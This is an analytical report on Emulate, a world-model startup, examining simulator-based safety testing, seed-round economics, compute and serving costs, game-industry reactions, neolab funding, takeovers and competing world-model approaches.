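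Driverless cars most clearly show both the promise and the difficulty of using generated worlds. Waymo (2026) announced a simulator built on Genie 3 and thanked all three of Emulate's founders, among others, for their help. The simulator generates both camera footage and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, rearrange the road, or replay a real drive with the car taking a different route. They can also send the simulated car towards a tornado, a flooded street, a lorry facing the wrong way or an elephant.

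Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver by then, but even that much driving will include very few encounters with elephants. Simulating one can show that the car's software fails to recognise the animal or brakes too late, and engineers can then fix the fault. But Waymo published no measurements of how closely the simulator matches reality, and the match would be hard to measure for the rarest events because there are few recordings to compare with. One of Waymo's examples shows the Golden Gate Bridge in light snow. The snow may look realistic even if the simulated road has the wrong grip, in which case driving well in the simulation wouldn't show that the car can handle real ice.

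The evidence supports using world models to rank policies, but they give only rough estimates of how often those policies fail. They can also find dangers for people to check. The evidence does not support using them to certify that a robot or car is safe. Showing that still takes data from real use, gathered carefully and in stages.

### Faster agents as a safety problem

Letting a robot make its early mistakes in a generated world clearly improves safety, but such worlds could also speed up the arrival of very capable agents. At present, people have to build environments, invent tasks and judge results. In the SIMA 2 experiment, Genie generated the environment, while Gemini invented the tasks and judged the results. The SIMA Team suggested that such an agent could in principle keep inventing and learning tasks indefinitely. If that worked at scale, agents might gain abilities faster than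 anyone could test them outside the simulator.

Hafner and colleagues noted that models like Genie 3 often need many chips to run one scene in real time, so unlimited practice currently takes a lot of computing power. The skills SIMA 2 learned in generated worlds were modest, and robots still need real recordings. But Emulate and its rivals would be trying to remove these limits, and a world model accurate enough to test a robot properly would also be an excellent place to train one. Because safer testing would bring faster training with it, it is important that developers use some of the time saved to check what their agents do in the real world.

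## What would $700 million buy, and where could revenue come from?

A full $700 million would buy about 18.9 per cent of Emulate if $3.7 billion is the post-money valuation, which is the more likely reading of the reports, or about 15.9 per cent if it is the pre-money valuation. If Emulate were later worth $10 billion, that difference of three percentage points would be worth about $300 million.

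The founders, their staff and any earlier backers would hold the rest. The split among the three founders is not known. Startups usually set aside a block of shares for future employees, and new investors often insist that it come out of the existing owners' stake. If that block were 10 per cent and there were no earlier backers, the founders would together keep about 71 per cent on the more likely reading.

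Every later sale of new shares shrinks these stakes. If Emulate holds two more rounds and sells 15 per cent of the enlarged company each time, the seed investors' 18.9 per cent falls to 18.9 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 13.7 per cent. Emulate will probably need such rounds because it needs so much computing power. After them, the company would have to be worth about $5.1 billion for the seed investors' shares to be worth the $700 million they paid, and about $51 billion for them to make ten times their money.

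### What happens if Emulate sells for less

Venture investors seldom buy the same kind of share that founders hold. They usually buy preferred shares, which carry a liquidation preference, a right to take money out of a sale before the ordinary shareholders get anything. In the most common form, the investors can either take back what they paid or convert to ordinary shares and take their percentage, whichever is more:

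payout = the larger of min(S, I) and s × S

S is the sale price, I is the amount invested and s is the investors' stake. In a harsher form, called participating preferred, the investors take their money back and then take their percentage of what remains. The table assumes a $700 million investment, an 18.9 per cent stake, and no debts or later rounds.

| Sale price | Ordinary shares | Standard preference | Participating preference |
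|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $95 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| $1 billion | $189 million | $700 million | $757 million |
| $2 billion | $378 million | $700 million | $946 million |
| $5 billion | $946 million | $946 million | $1,514 million |

With the standard preference, the investors get their money back in any sale above $700 million, and they gain by converting to common shares only if the price exceeds $3.7 billion. In a $1 billion sale, the founders and staff would share $300 million despite owning four fifths of the company. The preference also means the reported valuation slightly overstates what Emulate is worth, because it applies the price of the investors' protected shares to every share, including the founders' unprotected ones.

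Investors often also negotiate anti-dilution terms, which give them extra shares if the company later sells stock at a lower price. They may pay in instalments tied to technical milestones, or ask for a board seat. The contract also has to define a sale carefully, because a large technology company could hire the founders and license their software without buying Emulate.

None of this helps investors much if the company fails. A startup that spent its cash on renting chips has no chips to sell, and a liquidation preference is worth nothing if no money is left. The terms of Emulate's round are unknown.

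### An illustrative budget

Emulate has published no budget, so the figures here are an illustration of how far $700 million might go. The largest item would almost certainly be computing. At an assumed rent of $4 an hour for a leading AI chip, 10,000 chips running day and night for a year cost:

10,000 × 8,760 hours × $4 ≈ $350 million

Buying the chips might not be cheaper than renting them at first. Goldman put the price of an Nvidia H200, a chip that some world-model companies use, at up to $40,000. Ten thousand of them would cost up to $400 million, not including servers, cabling, a building or electricity. At $4 an hour, renting one chip would cost $40,000 after about 14 months.

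The closest guide to Emulate's staffing is Odyssey, a rival developer of world models. It has 55 employees in London, Zurich and Palo Alto, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world*. If Emulate hired as many people at an average cash cost of $1 million a year each, its annual payroll would be $55 million. That average is a guess, and a few highly paid researchers could raise it a lot.

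Data is harder to price. Goldman noted that video is more complex than text and harder to collect, label and train on at scale. Robot recordings are even scarcer because somebody has to operate the robot. If the operator and machine together cost an assumed $100 an hour, 100,000 hours of recordings would cost $10 million. The budget below adds $20 million for licensed video.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
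|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 at $4 an hour | $350 million |
| Staff | 55 people at $1 million each | $55 million |
| Data | Robot recordings and licensed video | $30 million |
| Everything else | Storage, offices, legal work, testing | $25 million |
| Total | | $460 million |

On these assumptions, $700 million lasts about 18 months. The number of chips affects this far more than anything else in the table. With 5,000 chips the money lasts almost two and a half years, and with 20,000 it lasts ten months. Doubling everyone's pay would make the money run out only two months sooner.

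Running 10,000 chips for a year would provide far more computing than the early Genie models needed. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter per token. Genie 1's dynamics model had 10.1 billion parameters and 942 billion training tokens, so training it would take about 6 × 10²² calculations. If a modern chip sustains 400 trillion calculations a second, that is about 40,000 chip-hours, or four hours on all 10,000 chips, at a cost of roughly $160,000.

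But Genie 1 made tiny pictures. Genie 3's frames have 64 times as many pixels, and it shows 2.4 times as many frames per second. If the cost grew in proportion, training on the same number of hours of video would cost about $24 million, and training a model ten times as large would cost about $240 million. That single run would use two thirds of the year's computing budget, and laboratories make many smaller runs before they risk a large one. Better compression could cut the cost severalfold, while a longer memory would raise it. On this estimate, $700 million looks like enough for one or two serious attempts to match or surpass Genie 3.

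Some of Emulate's competitors get help with these costs. Amazon and the investment arms of chipmakers Nvidia and AMD backed Odyssey, and The Irish Times reported that Odyssey's partnerships with chip companies would offset part of its costs. In return, Odyssey made Amazon its preferred cloud provider and agreed to use Amazon's Trainium chips, so Amazon will probably get some of its investment back as cloud revenue. The three firms named in the Emulate reports are venture capital firms with no chips to offer. Emulate could sign a separate deal with a chipmaker, but it might then have to adapt its software to unfamiliar hardware.

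### What an hour in a generated world costs

The company can plan its training costs, but the cost of serving customers rises with every hour they use its models. Odyssey's chief executive, Oliver Cameron, told the Financial Times in June 2026, in an article carried by The Irish Times, that running Odyssey's models cost $2 to $4 per person per hour, excluding training.

The cost is high because each user needs so much of a chip. A chatbot company can serve many people from one chip, since they pause to read and type, and the chip can work on several replies together. A world model must keep producing frames even when the user stands still. Cameron has said that Odyssey 2, one of the company's models, uses a whole H200 for each user who connects through the developer interface, as Goldman reported. When Google launched Project Genie, Shlomi Fruchter also said that during a session "there's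 a chip somewhere that's only yours", according to TechCrunch's *I built marshmallow castles in Google's new AI world generator*.

Cameron's statements also provide a rough check on the $4 rent assumed above. If each user occupies one chip and costs $2 to $4 an hour, Odyssey probably pays about that much for the chip. The check fails if a newer Odyssey model lets users share a chip, because the chip could then cost more.

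Idle chips can raise the cost of each hour of play. People tend to play in the evening, so a company that rents enough chips for the busiest hour will leave many unused overnight. If a chip rents for $4 an hour and customers use it only 40 per cent of the time, each hour of play costs $10. It is unclear whether Cameron's figure includes idle time.

These costs can be compared with the price of Google's AI Ultra plan, which includes Project Genie. The plan cost $250 a month when Project Genie launched, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Project Genie virtual world generator* (2026). In May, Google (2026) cut the price to $200 and left Project Genie out of a new $100 version. Google runs Genie on its own chips and hasn't disclosed what a session costs. The table applies Odyssey's costs to three kinds of customer.

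| Use per month | At $2 an hour | At $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One 60-second session a day | $1 | $2 |
| 20 hours | $40 | $80 |
| 60 hours | $120 | $240 |

Someone who played 20 hours a month would use up between a fifth and two fifths of the $200 fee. The fee also has to pay for YouTube Premium, a large amount of storage, and heavy use of Google's Gemini models, which is why many people subscribe. At 60 hours a month, or two hours a day, the worlds alone could cost more than the fee.

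Session limits keep Google well away from that situation. To spend 20 hours in one-minute worlds, a subscriber would have to start 1,200 of them, or 40 a day. Fruchter told TechCrunch that Google set the 60-second limit so that more people could try the product, and that longer sessions would add little because people could still do only so much in the worlds. Google's *Get started with Project Genie*, a help page from before the November update, warned users that they might have to queue when demand was high. It also said that worlds didn't use AI credits, the subscriber allowance that some other Google tools draw on. So Google was rationing chips through time limits and queues, which reveals little about what anyone would pay for an hour.

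A flat monthly fee is risky for any service whose costs rise with use. McNeal (2026) reported in *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits* that subscribers had noticed a sharp drop in their Gemini quotas after 1 December. The complaints concern Gemini, not Project Genie, but a startup selling unlimited worlds for a fixed price would face the same pressure without a search business to absorb the loss.

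Emulate could try to cover the illustrative $460 million budget by selling time in its worlds directly to the public. If an hour cost $4 to serve and sold for $8, it would need to sell 115 million hours a year. That is about 480,000 people each playing 20 hours and paying $160 a month, and few people pay that much for any entertainment subscription. If the cost of an hour fell to 40 cents and the price to $1, Emulate would need about 3.2 million people paying $20 a month, which is difficult but possible for a successful game. A consumer business therefore depends on making the models roughly ten times cheaper to run and giving people a reason to stay for more than a few minutes.

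### Project Genie and the fall in game shares

Investors reacted to Google's Project Genie as though generated worlds might soon compete with the games industry. Google opened it to Ultra subscribers in the United States on 29 January 2026. They could describe or upload a scene and walk around in it for a minute, and some soon made imitations of Nintendo games. Reuters' *Videogame stocks slide on Google's AI model* (2026) reported steep falls the next afternoon, and The Verge's *Video game company stock prices dip* gave the closing prices.

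| Company | Main business | Fall in afternoon trading | Fall at the close | Closing price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-Two | Publishes *Grand Theft Auto* | 10% | 7.9% | $220.30 |
| Roblox | Runs a platform of user-made games | Over 12% | 13.2% | $65.76 |
| Unity | Sells a game engine | 21% | 24.2% | $29.10 |

Take-Two recovered a little before trading ended, while Unity and Roblox kept falling. The order of the losses makes sense if investors feared that world models would replace game engines. Unity sells a game engine, Roblox depends on people building worlds with its tools, and Take-Two owns a famous series that rivals can't legally copy. Unity's shares would have had to rise 32 per cent to return to the previous day's price.

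Analysts and executives mostly thought the market had overreacted, according to Sherwood News' *Video game experts say Google’s Project Genie isn’t an industry killer* (2026). Piotr Poniatowski of mBank called Project Genie a "one-minute-long walking simulator generator" and noted that users couldn't crouch, climb, dodge or shoot. Andrew Marok of Raymond James, who upgraded Take-Two, argued that investors had been too quick to conclude from the ability to generate environments that engines were obsolete. Large commercial games still need the predictability of an engine. Joost van Dreunen, who runs the analytics firm Aldora and teaches at New York University, said the lasting value in games lies in established series and player communities, which take years to build.

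The companies responded with their own AI tools. Roblox opened a test version of a system that generates working objects, such as a car with wheels that turn. Unity's chief executive, Matthew Bromberg, told investors that world models would give developers inspiration and assets but would not replace game engines. He also promised a tool that would let developers create complete casual games from a written description.

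Bromberg had an obvious interest in calming Unity's shareholders, but Genie 3's unreliable controls support Marok's argument. Poniatowski's complaint about the one-minute limit was weaker, because Google chose that limit to share out its chips. If a sentence is enough to make a casual game in Unity, as Bromberg promised, cheap generated games may flood the market whether or not world models improve.

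The shares did not recover immediately. Sherwood News reported in February that game companies had lost billions of dollars in value since the launch and that the reassurances had not convinced investors. Other bad news then made it harder to tell how much of the weakness was due to Genie. Palumbo's *It Was a Busy Week for Videogames* described a later 4.7 per cent drop in Take-Two's shares on the day Epic Games announced more than 1,000 layoffs. Epic attributed the layoffs to a decline in time spent playing *Fortnite* that had begun in 2025, before Project Genie existed.

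The sell-off is poor evidence of Emulate's future revenue. Shareholders were guessing how much existing companies might lose, and those losses wouldn't necessarily become income for the company that makes the world model. If games become much cheaper to produce, players may get most of the benefit through lower prices. Many players also dislike AI-generated material. Sherwood News cited Running With Scissors, a publisher that cancelled a planned game after a hostile reaction to AI-generated graphics in its trailer.

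### Who might pay

Professional users are a better prospect than players because the hourly cost matters less to them. A film designer who spent 100 hours a month exploring sets would cost $200 to $400 to serve, which is small next to a salary. A game studio could also use generated worlds to try out ideas before building them in an engine. Google quoted Fruchter saying that early testers were exploring game ideas and that filmmakers would like to try out environments for their movies. That shows interest, but nobody in the article had paid for anything beyond a subscription.

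A few narrower products may be closer to regular sales. Goldman described software from the Israeli company Decart that lets shoppers try on clothes virtually and video streamers change their surroundings as they broadcast. Neither use requires a simulated world that stays consistent for an hour, so current models may already be good enough.

Testing robots in simulation would cost much less than testing real ones. At $4 an hour, an eight-second simulated attempt costs less than a cent, so the 30,000 attempts needed to check for a failure rate of one in 10,000 would cost about $270. On a real robot, at a minute per attempt and the $100 an hour assumed earlier, they would take 500 hours and cost $50,000. Robot models may need several camera views and run more slowly, but simulation would still be far cheaper even if its cost rose tenfold. The main obstacle is the simulation's accuracy. Robot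 makers that can adapt an open model themselves may also see no reason to buy one.

The clearest example of a company using a Genie model for serious work is Waymo, which built its self-driving simulator on Genie 3. But Waymo and Google share a parent company, so the arrangement doesn't show what an independent customer would pay. Other self-driving companies might prefer a supplier unrelated to a competitor. They would want a model trained on data from their own sensors, which means a long project for each customer and probably few customers.

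Training environments for AI agents could use the most hours, because a laboratory might run thousands of agents at once, around the clock. A million hours of practice would cost $2 million to $4 million to serve at Odyssey's rates, which a large AI laboratory could easily afford if the practice made its agents noticeably better. This market also suits Parker-Holder and Ball's earlier research. But the laboratories with the most money are also the most able to build their own world models. In the main published example, SIMA 2, Google trained its own agent in its own world model.

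Government work is another possible source of revenue. Cameron includes defence among the uses for Odyssey's models, and IQT, a fund affiliated with the CIA, took part in Odyssey's funding round. That investment suggests that somebody in government wants to follow the technology, but it doesn't mean that an agency has ordered anything.

Robotics and agent training look like the most promising markets for Emulate, mainly because customers there would compare a price of a few dollars an hour with the cost of real machines and hand-built simulators. There is little public evidence in any market that customers are paying for world models. The one clear price is Google's $200 a month, which buys a bundle that includes Project Genie as a small, experimental part. Emulate would probably spend most of its first $700 million before learning which customers were willing to pay.

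## Why do investors back researchers who leave large laboratories?

In 2026 several researchers raised more than Emulate's reported $700 million seed round for companies that also had no known product, though a round of that size would once have been extraordinary for such a company. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, uses the name "neolabs" for AI companies founded in the past two years, many of them by veterans of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. His examples include Recursive Superintelligence and Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver started after leaving DeepMind.

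Dina listed Emulate's talks alongside Ineffable's $1.1 billion round and a $1.03 billion round for AMI Labs, the world-model company of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. On 2 December, Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that Discovery Loop, which he had founded in August with three other long-time Google researchers, had raised $1.2 billion. In *Ex-DeepMind Duo's Robot-Brain Startup Embo Raises $110 Million Seed*, Faisal (2026) reported a smaller round of $110 million for Embo, whose leaders, Danijar Hafner and Wilson Yan, built the Minecraft agent Dreamer 4 at DeepMind.

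| Company | Founders' former employer | Date in 2026 | Sum | Valuation | Product at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulate | Google DeepMind | September (talks only) | Up to $700 million | Probably $3.7 billion post-money | None known |
| Discovery Loop | Google | December | $1.2 billion | Not disclosed | None on sale |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind | April | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion, probably post-money | None announced |
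| AMI Labs | Meta | March | $1.03 billion | Reportedly $3.5 billion pre-money | None announced |
| World Labs | Stanford University | February | $1 billion | $5 billion, type not stated | Marble, which generates 3D worlds |
| Odyssey | Self-driving car companies | June | $310 million | $1.45 billion post-money | World models for developers |
| Decart | No large laboratory | May | $300 million | About $4 billion, type not stated | World models and chip software |
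| Embo | Google DeepMind | November | $110 million | Not reported | None announced |

Two of these valuations are inferences. Ineffable's $5.1 billion appears to be post-money, because subtracting the new $1.1 billion leaves exactly $4 billion, and negotiators tend to settle on round numbers. The Decart figure is inferred from Deutscher (2026), who wrote in *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B* that the price was nearly twice Decart's reported valuation after its May round.

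Investors in these companies tend to buy about a fifth of the shares. They bought 21 per cent of Odyssey, 22 per cent of Ineffable, 23 per cent of AMI Labs, and either 17 or 20 per cent of World Labs, depending on whether its $5 billion valuation includes the new investment. Emulate's investors would get a similar stake, at 19 per cent. Companies with more to offer customers sell smaller stakes. Decart sold roughly 7 or 8 per cent. SiliconANGLE's *World model startup Runway closes $315M funding round* (2026) reports that Runway, an older developer of video and world models, raised $315 million at a $5.3 billion valuation, or about 6 per cent. Runway had well-known customers and had reportedly been aiming for $300 million in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2025.

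Emulate's valuation mostly reflects how much money it wants to raise. If founders need $700 million and will sell only about a fifth of their company, it has to be valued at about $3.5 billion, regardless of what it owns. Founders resist selling much more because later rounds will shrink their stake again, and investors want them to own enough to have a reason to stay.

Researchers need a strong reputation to ask for $700 million. Odyssey, which already had models that developers could use, had a pre-money valuation of $1.14 billion. Emulate's $3 billion valuation is more than two and a half times that. Three months of rising prices may explain some of the difference, but much of it is probably a premium for having led Genie. Embo's founders also came from DeepMind and had worked on Dreamer 4, but they raised less than a sixth of the sum under discussion for Emulate. Without knowing Embo's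 valuation, outsiders can't tell whether it sold its shares at a lower price or asked for less money.

World Labs, AMI Labs, General Intuition, Runway, Odyssey, Decart and Embo together raised about $3.4 billion in 2026. The field's total must be higher, since this figure counts only one round from each of seven companies. The Information reported that two more founders were talking to investors. Joel Jang, who had worked on Nvidia's model for humanoid robots, wanted tens of millions of dollars for Dream Labs, and Sherry Yang, a New York University professor and DeepMind researcher, wanted $100 million for One World AI.

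### The case for paying so much so early

Very few people have trained a large interactive world model, and much of what Emulate's founders know isn't in Google's announcements. They know which approaches failed, for example, and knowing this can save a new company months of rented chips.

But this knowledge is getting less scarce. Google lists about four times as many main contributors to Genie 4 as to Genie 3, and any of them can leave too. A rival that hires five of them gets a good part of what Emulate's investors are paying for.

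Investors also want to buy in before a company becomes expensive. Heather Gorham, then a partner at the venture firm Flying Fish, approached Silver in early 2024, nearly two years before he left DeepMind. According to Kahn, she hoped for an early share in any company he might start. Flying Fish made the first investment in Ineffable and joined its seed round, and Gorham has since joined Ineffable herself.

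World models appeal to investors who feel they missed language models. Dina described the field as less crowded. Jay Zaveri of Natural Capital, which backed Odyssey, told the Financial Times that world models belonged to a "second wave of AI". In an article carried by The Irish Times, Luna Schmid of GV, Google's venture arm, expected heavy spending to lead to a "GPT-3" moment, referring to the 2020 language model that preceded the present boom. Zaveri and Schmid had both just invested in the company they were discussing. The GPT-3 analogy also leaves out that robot recordings are scarcer than text.

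A venture firm can back several laboratories without knowing which will succeed, because the gains from one enormously valuable company can cover the losses from several failures. Lightspeed co-led Ineffable's round, joined Discovery Loop's and is reportedly co-leading Emulate's. Khosla Ventures co-led Discovery Loop's round and joined Embo's.

The arithmetic is less outlandish than the valuations. Suppose Emulate's seed investors either make ten times their money, with probability p, or get back only a fraction r of it. They break even on average when:

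p × 10 + (1 − p) × r = 1

If failure returns nothing, r is 0 and p has to be 10 per cent. If a sale of the failed company returns half the money, r is 0.5 and p has to be about 5 per cent. An investor who believes that a large company will always want the team can therefore justify a bet that is about half as likely to succeed. The chance of a sale is thus an important part of the case for Emulate.

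### Two takeovers in the autumn of 2026

On 28 September, soon after Emulate's talks became public, the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy the world-model developer World Labs for $8.2 billion in AMD shares (Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*). AMD had helped fund World Labs only seven months earlier. Nvidia, AMD's main rival, also invested in that round and would make a good return, according to *AMD acquires world model developer World Labs for $8.2B* (Deutscher, 2026).

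The investors in that $1 billion round made a paper gain of 64 per cent if the $5 billion valuation was post-money, or 37 per cent if it was pre-money. Neither gain is certain, because the payment is in shares, whose price can change, and the sale has not closed. World Labs (2026) expected it to close by the end of the year if regulators approved.

Amazon's deal with Decart, announced on 23 November, is much weaker evidence for the value of world models. Amazon is paying about $7.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's sources, to hire Decart's founders and research team and buy the technology behind DOS, software that makes AI models run more efficiently on a given chip. Deutscher reported that the deal leaves out Decart's world models, Lucy and Oasis. Lucy already had users, according to The Next Web's *Decart raises $300M*.

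Anthropic had wanted Decart for much the same reason. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the two were discussing a $6 billion sale, and one of its sources said Decart's team would join the group responsible for inference and performance, which means running finished models quickly and cheaply. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Walks Away From ₹52,800 Crore Deal To Acquire Decart AI* that Anthropic withdrew after completing due diligence, a buyer's detailed inspection of a company. Globes' *Anthropic decides against $6b Decart acquisition* (2026) relayed the news from Bloomberg on 8 September. Luckily for Decart, Amazon made a higher offer.

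Building world models may still have helped Decart indirectly. To make a model produce a frame every few hundredths of a second, developers have to learn to use chips efficiently, a skill that is very valuable to any company that runs chatbots for millions of people. If Emulate solves the same problem, it might be able to sell that expertise even if its worlds disappoint. Nothing public indicates whether its founders already have it.

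In both deals the buyer already knew the company well. AMD had worked with World Labs since 2025 to run the startup's models on AMD chips. Amazon's engineers had worked with Decart on Trainium chips since the same year. Emulate has no reported partner of this kind.

Neither takeover shows whether a sale limits investors' losses, because both companies fetched more than their previous valuations. Better evidence would come from a laboratory that had failed at its main aim and was running out of cash but still found a buyer. If Emulate's investors have a standard liquidation preference and no later investors rank ahead of them, any sale above $700 million, less than a tenth of what either AMD or Amazon offered, would return their money.

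A buyer can hire a struggling company's best researchers instead of paying $700 million for the company. Startups are also most likely to need rescuing after a fall in AI spending, which would make AMD and Amazon less willing to rescue them. An investor with stakes in five such laboratories could find that all five need a buyer in the same month. The autumn's prices are a poor guide to what buyers would pay then.

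World Labs' $8.2 billion is the highest price so far for a company known mainly for its world models. If Emulate sold for that much without raising any more money, its seed investors would get back about 2.2 times what they put in. After two more rounds of the size assumed earlier, they would get back about 1.6 times. Either result would be a modest success, far below the tenfold return needed to cover losses on failed companies.

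### Prices without products

HedgeCo Insights' *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) states the main objection, which is that investors had priced a three-month-old company on its founders' "pedigree" while its commercial plans remained undefined. Discovery Loop had 43 people when it announced the round, so it had raised about $28 million per person.

A founder's reputation does help a company recruit, however. Dean wrote that thousands of people applied within 24 hours of the launch and that the company held more than 400 interviews before it had an office. Silver persuaded four former DeepMind colleagues to join Ineffable. Three of them had worked with him on AlphaStar, the system that beat top players at StarCraft II. A less famous founder with the same money would have struggled to hire the same people. Investors in a neolab are partly paying for this ability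 to recruit, which is strongest in the first few months. That may be another reason the rounds come so early.

A neolab's main asset is its people, and investors have no guarantee that they will stay. Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati co-founded, raised about $2 billion in 2025 at a reported valuation of $12 billion. That autumn it released its first product, a tool for adapting existing AI models to new tasks. In January 2026, two of its co-founders returned to OpenAI.

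Safe Superintelligence is a purer case, because its founders said from the start that they would sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024, and it raised its first $1 billion at a reported valuation of about $5 billion. By January 2026 it had raised $3 billion in total and was reportedly worth as much as $30 billion (Kahn 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). The first investors' stakes had grown several times in value on paper, but that value was based on what later investors were willing to pay, and there were no sales to check it against.

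Kahn still counted both companies among the neolabs in September 2026, so neither had become part of a larger company by then. Backers of famous researchers have done well whenever another investor or a buyer came along, as at World Labs, which was only two years old when AMD made its offer. No neolab has yet repaid its investors out of profits. Most have had too little time, so this isn't evidence of failure, but Emulate's price depends on an approach that has yet to produce that kind of return.

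Critics also object when suppliers fund their own customers, as Amazon did with Odyssey. Nvidia has invested in World Labs, Runway, Odyssey and Embo. AMD or its venture arm has invested in all of these except Embo. Decart presented the overlap as a strength, announcing its May round with a headline about technology leaders who were both customers and investors.

Chipmakers that invest in startups can push valuations up because some of their money comes back as chip sales. Suppose a chipmaker invests $100 million in a startup, which spends $60 million of it on chips that cost the chipmaker $24 million to produce. The chipmaker earns $36 million on the chips, so its stake costs it a net $64 million, while a venture firm would have paid the full $100 million for the same shares. The chipmaker can therefore accept a higher valuation, and it also reports $60 million in sales that it financed itself.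 The advantage disappears if the startup would have bought those chips anyway.

Such deals can also have sensible motives. Ron Diamant, a vice-president at Amazon's cloud business, said that Odyssey's input would help Amazon develop Trainium, and a demanding customer is useful to a company trying to catch up with Nvidia. But a single slump could hit the startup's funding, chip supply and main shareholder at the same time.

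This objection has little force against Emulate's round as reported, since none of the three reported investors sells chips. The objection about reputation fully applies. Parker-Holder, Ball and McGill helped build one of the best existing world models, which is good evidence that they can build another but much weaker evidence that they can find customers. They did all their published work on world models at universities or at a company that could afford to wait for revenue.

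### Departures from Google

Emulate was one of several companies that Google researchers founded in 2026. In early August, during Emulate's first month, Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu succeeded him. Dean, who had been Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop that same month with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. In June, while still at Google, he had invested his own money in Odyssey.

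The dates only weakly support the idea that the change in leadership caused the departures. Silver had left by January, after several months on sabbatical, and Ineffable had been a legal entity since November 2025. Some of his former colleagues on AlphaGo and its successors had left before that to found Reflection AI.

Silver's reasons for leaving are the best documented, though they come from a person familiar with his thinking. He had told friends that he wanted to return to the "awe and wonder" of solving the hardest problems in AI. He also disagreed with the field's direction. On a DeepMind podcast in 2025, he argued that language models were powerful but limited by what humans already know, and that AI would have to discover things for itself through trial and error. A researcher with that view might prefer a laboratory devoted to that approach over one whose main commercial product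 is a language model.

Dean's announcement describes what Discovery Loop will do but doesn't explain why its founders left Google. He wrote that they wanted to build AI that solves important problems in machine learning, science and engineering, and to bring the benefits to the world much faster. "Faster" might imply that Google was too slow, or it might just be common founder language. Embo also describes its project without mentioning a grievance. Its stated goal is a robot that can cope with unfamiliar situations without painstaking preparation.

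None of these people gave money as a reason for leaving, but it must still affect how many researchers leave, because a founder can now own shares worth hundreds of millions of dollars before the company has a product. On the assumptions used earlier, Emulate's three founders would together own shares worth some $2.6 billion on paper. Large laboratories can raise salaries, but few can match that. Silver's and Dean's reasons may be unrelated to those of Emulate's founders, who have not given any.

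Kahn wrote that the departures had contributed to a perception that DeepMind was struggling. By Fortune's count, though, the laboratory was still hiring about two people in research and advanced engineering for each one it lost. That count doesn't measure how good the people were, and two new recruits can't easily make up for the loss of someone like Silver or Dean.

Google has also kept a financial interest in the companies of some people who left. Its parent company, Alphabet, invested in Discovery Loop. Ineffable signed a deal in July for computing power from Google Cloud, and GV owns part of Odyssey. If these companies succeed, Google will earn something from research it no longer controls. The reports on Emulate don't mention any such arrangement.

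### The British setting

Ineffable, Odyssey and Emulate, which all operate at least partly in Britain, raised or sought a combined $2.1 billion between April and September 2026. Ineffable is a London company, and its seed round was Europe's largest up to that point. Only some of Odyssey's staff are in London. Emulate's $700 million would be well below Ineffable's total but more than twice Odyssey's.

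The main reason is probably DeepMind, which has been based in London since 2010 and has drawn researchers there from around the world. When they leave, many have homes, families and former colleagues nearby. British universities also help keep them there, and Silver is still a professor at University College London.

Some investors in these startups have ties to governments. The state-owned British Business Bank and Sovereign AI, a British government fund for AI companies, reportedly backed Ineffable, and the CIA-affiliated fund IQT holds a stake in Odyssey. Press reports name only private firms as Emulate's backers.

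Much of the money may leave Britain. Ineffable gets computing power from Google and Odyssey gets it from Amazon, both American companies that use chips designed in the United States. In the illustrative budget for Emulate, chips account for about three quarters of the spending. Unless Emulate rents them from a British supplier, most of a $700 million investment in a British company could go to American ones, though the salaries and whatever the researchers learn would stay in Britain.

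## How could Emulate compete with Google and other developers?

In the first reports about Emulate, Dina wrote that people consider world models a less crowded field than language models. That depends on what counts as a world model. Air Street Press describes a narrow definition from Jeff Hawke, Odyssey's technology chief, in which a world model learns how a scene evolves and samples possible futures step by step, based on the actions it is given. Hawke puts World Labs in a separate category, "spatial intelligence", and thinks the decision-making software in a robot or car is better called a behaviour model. By that definition, Emulate's direct rivals are the developers of interactive video, mainly Google, Odyssey, Decart, Runway and several Chinese companies.

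Investors use the term more loosely, to also include AMI Labs, World Labs, Nvidia, Embo and General Intuition. The Information adds Meta, Tencent and ByteDance, and Oreskovic mentions Wayve, which develops self-driving software and has its own world models. In total, more than a dozen serious developers are competing for very few known customers.

The best models also have similar scores. In *WorldRoamBench*'s first-person ranking, Genie 3, Alibaba's Happy Oyster and the best open model, which anyone can download, finished within two points of one another. Dina's description is fair in one respect, since no company yet dominates the business. Takeovers are reducing the number of independent suppliers, with World Labs going to AMD and Decart's research team to Amazon.

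### Four different predictions

These developers disagree about what a world model should predict.

| Approach | Developers | What goes in | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live video | Google, Odyssey, Decart, PixVerse | Past frames and an action or instruction | The next frame |
| Abstract representation | AMI Labs | A compressed description of the scene and an action | A description of the next scene |
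| Lasting 3D scene | World Labs | Text, pictures, video or a rough layout | The shape and colours of a whole place |
| Robot control | Embo, Nvidia | Camera pictures and an instruction | The robot's next movement, and often the next pictures |

Emulate's founders have worked on live video for years. The main advantage of live video is that almost any footage can be used for training, and both people and camera-equipped robots can use the output directly. But a model that has to draw every leaf and shadow uses much of its computing power on details that don't affect the task, and its drawing errors build up.

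### Odyssey-3 and PixVerse

Odyssey-3, released on 8 October 2026, is probably the closest thing to what Emulate might build. *Odyssey-3 基础世界模型登场* (杨, 2026) describes it as an autoregressive diffusion transformer, which puts it in the same broad family as Genie 2. The Korean news site Wikitree (2026) reports that it has 14 billion parameters, which would make it somewhat larger than Genie 1.

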